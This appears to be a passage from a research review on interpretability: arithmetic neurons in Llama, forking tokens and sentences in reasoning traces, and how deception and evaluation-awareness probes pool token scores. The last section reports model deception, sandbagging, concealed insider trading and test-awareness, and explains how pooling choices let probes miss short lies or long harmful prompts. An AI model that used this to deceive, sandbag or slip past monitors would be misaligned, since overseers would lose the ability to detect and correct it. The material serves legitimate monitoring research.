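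The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with its group's period, and the neuron's output direction lies largely in the plane that represents that period. The periods suit the decimal system, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24.

A single neuron in a group gives only a rough indication of the answer. For example, each period-5 neuron writes an arrow in a plane, and the arrow's length depends on the neuron's activation. These arrows add up to one that points roughly to the answer modulo 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 each produced an arrow that matched 22. Labels for individual neurons don't capture this coordination, which an algorithm requires.

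Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even sums, and either could count as a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, some probability moved from the right month to neighbouring months. A period of 2 can't identify the answer alone, but it helps to separate adjacent numbers that a long period barely distinguishes.

The neurons may also supply the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two quantities, which Feucht and colleagues call its gate and up activations. In one period-5 neuron, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up activation is high when the number of hours to add is 1 modulo 5. If each is roughly a wave, with $w = 2\pi/5$ and peaks set by $\varphi$ and $\psi$, their product is

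$$\cos(wa + \varphi)\cos(wb + \psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(a+b) + \varphi + \psi\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(a-b) + \varphi - \psi\big)$$

The first term depends on the sum, as the Clock requires, and several neurons with different peaks could cancel the second term. The same neuron is also a lookup-table entry, because it responds to a particular combination of remainders. When the model adds hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs in this way. In plain addition, however, the gate and up activations of all 28 neurons each respond to both numbers, so the formula may not describe how the model computes ordinary sums.

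Feucht and colleagues found further evidence that the waves matter by training probes for them on plain addition and using these probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The changes worked well on average, but they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, and the results varied between questions. The weekday results were also hard to interpret, because swaps worked best if Monday counted as 5, while changes to the waves worked best if Saturday counted as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, so others may handle calendar questions differently.

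### Which predictions still differ?

For the step that produces the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, the two views are largely compatible. Many of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues would describe as remainders and ranges are what we would expect from examining the parts of a wave-based computation one neuron at a time. Feucht and colleagues' groups show that these parts work together, which counts against calling this step an unordered collection of rules. But 28 neurons in one layer can't explain the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for each operation. Many of those are in later layers, and three of the four operations are not addition.

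The most common error fits both rules and waves, so it doesn't show which one the model uses. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. If a model gives equal weight to waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores only 1.12. Rules lead to the same mistake, because 158 and 168 both satisfy a rule for results ending in 8 and a rule for results between 150 and 180.

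Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether some of GPT-J's answers were 10 too low because it failed to carry. This is unlikely, because sums that require carrying were not significantly more common among those errors. They think the errors arise when the model converts the helix for the sum into an answer.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for missing rules in Llama 3 8B and did not find them. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Having a rule for a sum is therefore not enough, because the rule's strength on that sum also matters. These results are also consistent with a single algorithm that adds using noisy waves.

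A better test would look for neurons that fit only one account. Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules includes remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13. They dropped the divisors 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neurons matched them, which implies that some neurons did match the others. Waves based on the decimal system don't explain why a neuron would track remainders after division by 7. Such neurons might be used for multiplication or division, or match by chance, but if they matter for addition, the decimal waves don't fully explain it.

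The accounts also suggest different limits on generalization. If a model adds with waves, it should be able to add any pair of numbers whose tokens have the right waves, without a separate rule for each kind of pair. The fact that the same neurons also add months partly supports this, but rules about numbers would work for months too if the model first converted them to numbers. In GPT-J, the representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so even a general method for two-digit numbers might not extend to three digits.

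Llama's errors on months suggest that one answer can depend on both a general method and something more like a set of heuristics. The model was always right when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. In many of these errors, the model added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. Copying the activations from questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", into a plain sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of swaps. A general rule for subtracting 12 would not obviously become so much less reliable with each cycle, but separately learned associations between totals and months might. Feucht and colleagues leave this conversion for future work.

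Researchers could also compare rules and waves directly on the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done half of this by replacing the inputs of GPT-J's neurons with fitted waves. The other half would be to replace the same neurons' activations with simple on-off rules that have as many adjustable parameters as the waves. Comparing the results would show which description preserves more correct answers, especially on sums not used for fitting.

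## Reasoning traces: which tokens or sentences decide the answer?

Reasoning models write a trace before answering, often thousands of tokens long. They generate each token from the text before it, so any part of the trace can affect everything that follows. This lets researchers experiment on the text as well as on the network. They replace a token or a sentence, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes. Their results depend on how much text they replace and what they count as a change.

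### Tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens", single tokens that lead to a very different outcome if the model writes something else instead. They studied GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They first had it answer a question once, step by step. At every position in this text, they took up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They inserted each of these in turn, had the model finish the text 30 times, and recorded the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution for the position as a whole is

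$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

One question asked about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before position 34, the model's most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At position 34 it wrote "Mia", and from then on it nearly always answered Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Writing "Robin" there instead would have led to completely different answers. The model's confidence would be about 100% if measured at the last token, but about 40% if measured at the first.

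Other forks were at tokens that seem irrelevant to the answer. In one maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it did not. (The right answer is 21.) The bracket presumably matters because it begins a different phrase. The method finds the point where two continuations separate, but the words that change the answer may come later.

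Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in $o_t$ along each text. The share of questions with at least one such change ranged from 0% in a task about coin flips to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of four names, with 27% for school maths problems and 43% for general knowledge. These figures don't measure the share of tokens that are forks.

Their other measure also uses the token as its unit, but it concerns whether a token could have changed the outcome rather than whether one did. It is the probability of getting through the whole text without sampling a token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. The average for each task was only between 13 and 33%, since small risks add up over a long text. If 0.5% of the probability at each of 300 positions belongs to such tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is $0.995^{300}$, or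 22%. The coin-flip task averaged 20%, yet none of its questions had a sudden change, because the model happened not to write any of the risky tokens.

### Tokens the model is unsure about

Resampling every token is expensive. It took Bigelow and colleagues about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only about 30 questions for most tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used a much cheaper signal, the entropy of the model's prediction at each position:

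$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero if one token has probability 1 and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition maths problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. With natural logarithms, 0.672 is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

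Wang and colleagues also call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", but they chose this share themselves and didn't measure each token's effect on the answer. Entropy can be a poor guide to that effect. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and continues the same way after either, the entropy is 0.69 but the choice doesn't matter. If it gives one name a 95% probability and another 5%, the entropy is only 0.20, but the less likely name could lead to a different answer. Bigelow and colleagues would have tested that second name, while the entropy cutoff excludes the position.

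Wang and colleagues tested whether high-entropy tokens act as forks by varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, separately for tokens above and below the cutoff. Lowering it for high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it for the rest, and raising it for the rest could produce nonsense. We would expect much of this even if high-entropy tokens did not act as forks, because a lower temperature can hardly affect tokens that are already almost certain, and random choices in the middle of a word or formula are likely to cause errors.

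Wang and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for right answers, and training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. When they trained Qwen3-32B on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, it averaged 70.7% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when they used every token. Qwen3-8B scored about the same either way (54.2% and 53.7%), but training it on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The 8B model's results were also similar with 10, 20 or 50% of tokens. This is good evidence that the model learns mainly at positions where it has a real choice of tokens. But 20% of a 4,000-token trace is 800 tokens, and these results don't show that each of them affects the answer.

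*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples in which the more common token was the worse choice. The model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote a comma, a full stop or "The", and then left out part of the problem, such as the host in a question about a birthday party. When the researchers weakened a direction that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited", "one" or "Each" instead, included the missing quantity and got the right answer. The direction stayed weakened for the rest of the text, so that one token may not explain the whole difference. The paper calls the examples illustrative.

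### What does "Wait" do?

Researchers can also treat a word as one unit and pool all its occurrences. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared traces that ended in right answers with traces that ended in wrong ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph was 15.4% in right traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Therefore" had the opposite pattern, with 4.1% in right traces and 1.6% in wrong ones.

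This does not show that "Wait" causes errors, because the comparison pools different questions, and hard questions probably lead to both more doubts and more wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues also prevented the model from writing the five words most associated with wrong answers, including "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. In QwQ-32B, blocking that model's own five words reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 70.1%. In a third model, s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. So in the first two models, words that often accompany wrong answers seem to improve accuracy overall.

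Pooling every "Wait" also combines different uses of the word. Hwang and colleagues cut off traces at many points and measured the probability of the right answer, which often jumped. A "Wait" before the jump tended to introduce a new idea, as in "Wait, but actually", while a "Wait" after it usually introduced a check. A "Wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to be followed by a very large rise in that probability in the DeepSeek model as in s1.1-32B. However, the researchers sorted the two uses by position, and they say that finding out what each "Wait" does would require targeted changes to individual occurrences.

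They also varied which positions they counted. The average probability of "Wait" in right traces was 15.4% after a paragraph break, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. The same words were associated with right and wrong answers in each case, but the differences were weaker after full stops and over all positions. Symbols such as "$" and "=" also began to look meaningful there, because some problems contain more of them.

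### Replacing whole sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose sentences as their unit in *Thought Anchors* because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solves 25–75% of the time, with one right and one wrong trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A language model sorted the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 16% stated a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step.

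One way to measure a sentence's importance is to force an answer. The researchers stopped the trace just before the sentence, added text that made the model answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. They did the same just after the sentence and compared the two sets of answers. By this measure, sentences with calculations mattered most.

The other way is to resample. The researchers generated 100 rollouts that kept the sentence $S_i$ and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence, $T_i$, in its place. They let every rollout run to its end. Since $T_i$ often means the same as $S_i$, they kept only the replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They call the result counterfactual importance:

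$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer with a replacement. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the only possible answers are 19 and 20, and the model answers 19 in 90% of rollouts with the original sentence but in 50% with a replacement. The importance is then $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}$, or about 0.51.

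By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than calculations, and the same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both tests used the same traces and treated sentences as the unit, so the change of measure explains the different result. A calculation can supply the number that the model needs for its answer, so forced answers change once the model has written it. They therefore show when the answer becomes available. When researchers resample, they remove the calculation and let the model continue, and the model often does the same calculation again because its plan requires it. Resampling therefore shows when the model commits to a way of reaching the answer.

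The estimates for calculations are also less certain. When the model rewrites a calculation, the new sentence usually means much the same as the old one, so few replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten replacements.

In their main example, the model must say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching the right answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done any of the conversion.

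Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13. Three of them begin with "Let me try converting the". Two of these continue with "number" and lead to the right answer, while the third continues with "first few digits" and leads to a wrong one. A study of tokens might therefore find the fork at the sixth word. But the original sentence began with "Alternatively", so its fork could be at the first word. The choice of plan is similar each time, but the token that settles it depends on the wording. Five examples can't show how common this is.

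### When a sentence matters but none of its tokens does

A sentence can also change the answer without containing a forking token. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and raises the chance of the right answer from 40% to 90%, with each token adding 5 points:

$$p_{10} - p_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{10}(p_t - p_{t-1}) = 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

Suppose also that at each position the model was equally likely to write one other token. That token must lower the chance by 5 points, because the average over both options has to equal the chance before the choice. The two options at each position therefore differ by only 10 points.

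Bigelow and colleagues measure the distance between two answer distributions as the square root of the summed squared differences. In their survival analysis, a token counts as a major change if this distance exceeds 0.6. If there is only one wrong answer, each token choice in the example has a distance of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.14, while the whole sentence has a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.71. The same probabilities would therefore show a decisive fork in a study of sentences but none in a study of tokens.

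This could happen when a plan forms gradually over a sentence, so that the model can still switch to another plan after any one word. Conversely, if one token raises the chance of an answer by 30 points and a later token in the same sentence lowers it by 30, the sentence has no overall effect even though both tokens matter. In the question about the actress, "Mia" alone accounted for nearly all of the change, so a sentence would have been a larger unit than necessary.

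Researchers could find out how often each case occurs by resampling the same traces at both the sentence and token levels, but this would take a lot of compute. For a trace of average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, 100 rollouts per sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens if each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original trace. Thirty rollouts per token would take about 270 million, even with only one candidate token at each position. We can't directly compare the results of Bogdan and colleagues with those of Bigelow and colleagues, because Bogdan and colleagues did not resample individual tokens and the two studies used different models and problems.

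### Which sentences does the model look back at?

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much each attention head attends from one sentence to another, by averaging the attention between all pairs of tokens in the two sentences. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations.

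| Measure | What the researchers did | Sentences that scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Made the model answer before and after the sentence | Calculations |
| Resampling | Replaced the sentence and let the model finish | Plans and doubts |
| Receiver heads | Measured attention from later sentences | Plans, doubts and checks |

Resampling and receiver heads give similar results for sentences that express plans or doubts, but not for checks, which had low counterfactual importance. A check that confirms the answer may be useful to later sentences without changing the result.

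The evidence that receiver heads are special is mixed. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45. Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced its accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the researchers chose the heads with the most concentrated attention, and to 37.3% when they chose others from the same layers. This difference was statistically significant, but a head can matter to reasoning in general without attending most to the sentences that decide an answer. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

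Attention can be high without having any effect, so the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions for later tokens changed. Unlike resampling, this leaves the text unchanged and mostly captures direct effects, but it also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

Blocking attention and resampling gave estimates of one sentence's effect on another that had an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A sentence's receiver-head score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling, and 0.19 as measured by blocking attention. The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, and Bogdan and colleagues consider the 0.20 substantial, given that the measures are noisy and capture partly different effects. But with a correlation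 of 0.2, one ranking explains only about 4% of the variance in the other, so a list of the most important sentences will depend heavily on the method.

Averages by type also hide exceptions, such as a calculation that influenced much of the text after it. In one trace about printing page numbers, the model calculates that the digit 4 appears 89 times more often than 8. This sentence made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark later on the large difference, and also made several later checks more likely.

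### Why one trace may not be enough

A trace is only one of many that a model could have written. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut a trace wherever a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" began a new idea, and had the model continue from the end of each piece. In one case the original trace ended with 50, but the most common answer from the continuations was the correct one, 96. Across seven models, choosing the most common answer instead of the original trace's final answer raised accuracy by up to 13% on one 30-question maths exam and 10% on another, or about four and three questions.

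When a model got a question wrong, its answers tended to vary more from one cut to the next. An explanation of why the original trace ended in 50 might therefore describe a chance result, while an explanation of the answer 96 would describe something the model does more reliably. However, the gain doesn't show that "Wait" marks the right places to cut, because the baseline was a single answer and voting over several attempts could help wherever they begin.

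Even resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect if the model soon writes the same thing again. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time if it considers a certain plan and 30% of the time otherwise. Researchers remove the sentence that states the plan and resample from there, but in 80% of rollouts the model comes up with the plan again a few sentences later. Its accuracy falls only to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. The measured effect of the sentence is therefore 12 percentage points, even though considering the plan raises accuracy by 60.

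Keeping only replacements with a different meaning doesn't solve this problem, because the plan can return in a later sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is. In the example, the sentence is easy to remove but the plan it states is not, so the plan may be a better unit of analysis than any one sentence.

### Changing only how the trace is divided

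In most of these comparisons, the model or the measure changed along with the unit. Two studies from 2026 tried different ways of dividing up traces from the same models. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) asked in *Thinking Past the Answer* whether models keep reasoning after they have found the right answer. They split each trace at line breaks into "utterances" and forced the model to answer after each one. On a competition maths exam, Qwen3's accuracy was 58.3% with its full traces. Stopping each trace at the first correct answer, which requires knowing the answers in advance, would have raised accuracy to 91.7% and cut the average trace from 373 utterances to 30.

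The researchers preferred utterances because token counts depend on how wordy a model is. As a check, they also measured the lengths in tokens and still found the full traces much longer than necessary, so the conclusion holds for both units. But this check only counts the tokens in the same pieces, without forcing an answer after every token.

The finer division would matter for their other main result. They call overthinking harmful if the model would have answered correctly at some earlier point but ends with a wrong answer. Every boundary between utterances is also a boundary between tokens, so testing after every token would find at least as many such cases. Some of these cases would be lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among four options at ten points in a trace would be right at least once 94% of the time.

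Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain their result, because harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where guessing is easier. The argument is reasonable, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. It is better evidence that harmful overthinking exists than that it occurs at any particular rate, since the rate depends partly on how many times the researchers test each trace.

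In the other study, the unit made a large difference. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, trained models to reason more briefly by rewarding right answers whose traces became less uncertain over time. If $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$, the reward for a falling trend is

$$\Delta_t = H_{t-1} - H_t, \qquad S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t$$

where $\gamma = 0.9$ determines how quickly the effect of earlier changes fades. A step was normally a paragraph. The researchers also trained a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in which each token was a step.

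| Unit for the reward | AMC23 | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% | 24.2% | 58.1% | 8,474 |
| Token | 72.5% | 36.7% | 82.2% | 33.8% | 56.3% | 1,536 |
| Paragraph | 87.5% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 2,746 |

Rewarding tokens made the model worse on the three maths benchmarks but better on GPQA, a set of science questions. Xiong and colleagues explain that changes in entropy between tokens mostly reflect word choice, so the reward is noisy and pushes the model to skip necessary steps.

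That is plausible, but the change of unit may also have changed the time scale of the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a change in entropy loses about two thirds of its weight in the trend after ten steps, which is a substantial piece of reasoning if the steps are paragraphs but may be less than a sentence if they are tokens. Even with paragraphs, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered the average accuracy from 68.0% to about 59%. If Xiong and colleagues kept the same $\gamma$ for tokens, a value better suited to them might have narrowed the gap.

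Their result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that training works well on the most uncertain tokens. Wang and colleagues used entropy to choose where the model should learn from its right and wrong answers, and did not reward it for becoming more certain. A token can be a good place to adjust a model's choices even if the change in entropy from one token to the next reveals little about how its reasoning is progressing.

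## Whole episodes: from token scores to claims about deception

"The model lied to the user" and "the model knew it was being tested" are claims about an episode, meaning a complete conversation or agent run. A probe, however, scores each token. Researchers need a pooling rule, such as taking the average or the maximum, to turn thousands of token scores into one verdict. Changing the rule can reverse the verdict even if the model, the text and the probe stay the same.

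### Training a deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe works and tests many variants. The probe is trained on simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researchers insert each statement twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression then learns to predict which instruction the model received from the residual stream at each response token.

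They leave out the last five tokens of each response, because the probe could otherwise learn to recognise whether the statement is true. The partial response "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so any difference in the model's activations at that point must come from the instruction.

To score a whole response, Natarajan and colleagues average over its tokens, again without the last five. If $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's direction, the score is

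$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j = w^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\Big)$$

The right-hand side shows that averaging the scores is the same as applying the probe once to the average activation. With this rule, the unit is the whole response, and the score does not depend on where in the response the suspicious tokens were.

The original probe was trained on facts about whales, yet it had an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Results were much more mixed when Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows some of the AUCs. MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

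| Test | Original instructions | Best instructions for that test |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the model is told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The right-hand column is an upper bound, because it uses the best of 23 instruction pairs for each test, chosen after seeing the results. A single pair chosen in advance averaged 0.721. The low score for sandbagging doesn't contradict the original result, which came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on part of a test's own data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests, so Gemma's activations do differ between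 honest and deceptive responses. But a probe trained that way could also be using superficial differences between the two sets of responses.

### What the probe may detect instead

The training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it deceived anyone. The probe could therefore learn any feature that accompanies pretending to be a deceptive person, including the act of pretending itself. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, possibly because the probes distinguish creative writing from factual statements.

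Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC for Gemma and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, which is possible, but the result would look much the same if each probe had learned whatever its own instructions suggested.

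The choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in Gemma and 0.3% in Llama, but the comparison covered only fixed sets of tokens, such as the first five or all but the last ten. The three tests also included ones in which the model is told to lie. Such an instruction probably affects the whole response, so scoring any part of it is enough. The choice could matter more for an agent that works honestly for an hour and lies once.

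Published probes also read different tokens. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several probes and keeps each one's original rule for choosing tokens. One probe reads the last token of a statement, another reads the end-of-turn marker, and a third reads all but the last five tokens. Two papers that report a "deception score" for the same response may therefore have measured different parts of it.

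### One short lie and three pooling rules

Suppose a probe has scored three transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. In the first, the model tells a lie that takes ten tokens, each with a score of 3, and every other token scores 0. The second is honest but contains one stray token with a score of 5. The third is a harmless short story, and every token scores 0.5 because the probe responds weakly to fiction. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, three common rules are

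$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{rolling window} = \max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

The rolling window averages every run of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. With $w = 10$, the results are:

| Transcript | Mean | Maximum | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token lie | 0.03 | 3 | **3** |
| Honest, with one stray token | 0.005 | **5** | 0.5 |
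| Harmless story | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule ranks a different transcript as the most deceptive, and only the rolling window ranks the right one first, because the window is the same length as the lie. If the lie were a single "Yes" with a score of 3, the window would give it 0.3, less than either honest transcript. A lie spread over 200 tokens with a score of 0.4 each would also rank last. The window length is therefore a guess about how long a deceptive passage is, and a lie of omission may have no such passage.

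### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this problem with real data in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by a user rather than deception by a model, but the pooling rules are the same.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To make long attacks, they put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

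| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because both use a linear probe trained with the mean. Apart from the random seed and alarm threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each row, they differ only in how they pool the probe's scores afterwards. The second row uses a moving average that gives half the weight to the current token and half to the average so far. The probe with the mean missed nearly every long attack even though the evidence was in its token scores, so in this case the choice of unit caused the misses. If a 100-token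 request scores 10 points above the rest of a 900,000-token prompt, it raises the mean by about 0.001.

The probe in the third row learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still could not find a short request in a long prompt. The probe in the fourth row was also trained with such weights, but it takes the maximum when scoring. It caught every long attack but also flagged almost half of the harmless long prompts, because more tokens mean more chances of a stray high score. It flagged only 1.88% of ordinary short prompts. The threshold may be part of the problem, since Kramár and colleagues set it on short prompts. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but might also miss some attacks.

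The learned weights did work when the probe was trained on long prompts. The probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash can instead read the whole prompt and give a verdict, which needs no pooling rule. It missed 6.06% of the attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts, at more than 10,000 times the cost of a probe.

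The rolling window does less well when the harm is spread out. It missed 26.25% of test conversations in which the user's requests became malicious only over several turns. The moving average missed 5.41% of these, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every kind of input.

### Where to read evaluation awareness

Researchers also use probes to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. They often avoid pooling by reading a single token position, but the choice of position can matter as much as the choice of pooling method.

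*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten linear probes could predict, on four benchmarks, whether the model would produce a marker, the study's sign of evaluation awareness. The best position was just before the model began its reasoning. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 there, but its confidence interval included chance on two of the benchmarks. At the start of the reasoning, the same probe's median AUC was 0.609.

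Deeper into the reasoning, the scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks. But on another, BBH, several probes reached about 0.70 late in the reasoning, and one reached 0.86 in the response. Someone could conclude that awareness fades or grows as the model reasons, depending on which benchmarks they had. With so many probes and positions, a few high scores are likely by chance. One probe scored 0.931 on BBH before the reasoning began but below chance on WildChat, a collection of real user chats.

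*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a test and the other as ordinary use. The probes read the last token of the prompt. In five of six models, they worked best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were near chance after that. This model may lose the distinction early on, or it may represent it at other tokens, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the width of a line only at line breaks. So for this model, the researchers also averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens.

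As with any probe, even perfect accuracy would show only that the activations differ between prompts framed as tests and other prompts. Saying the model "knew" it was being tested usually implies more, such as that it would have acted differently without this information.

### From steps to episodes

Rates have units too. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deceiving the user at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over an episode of 200 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

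$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

A paper could truthfully report either that the agent is honest in 99% of its steps or that it deceives the user in 87% of its episodes. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps would likewise flag 87% of honest episodes. To keep false alarms to 1% of honest episodes, it could wrongly flag only about 0.005% of steps.

The result depends on the steps being independent, which is unlikely for an agent with a fixed goal. At the other extreme, an agent might deceive at every step in 1% of its episodes and never in the rest. The rate per step would still be 1%, and the rate per episode would also be 1%. Researchers can't work out one rate from the other without knowing how the deceptive steps cluster, so the simplest solution is to count deceptive episodes directly.

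### How much evidence is in 100,000 tokens?

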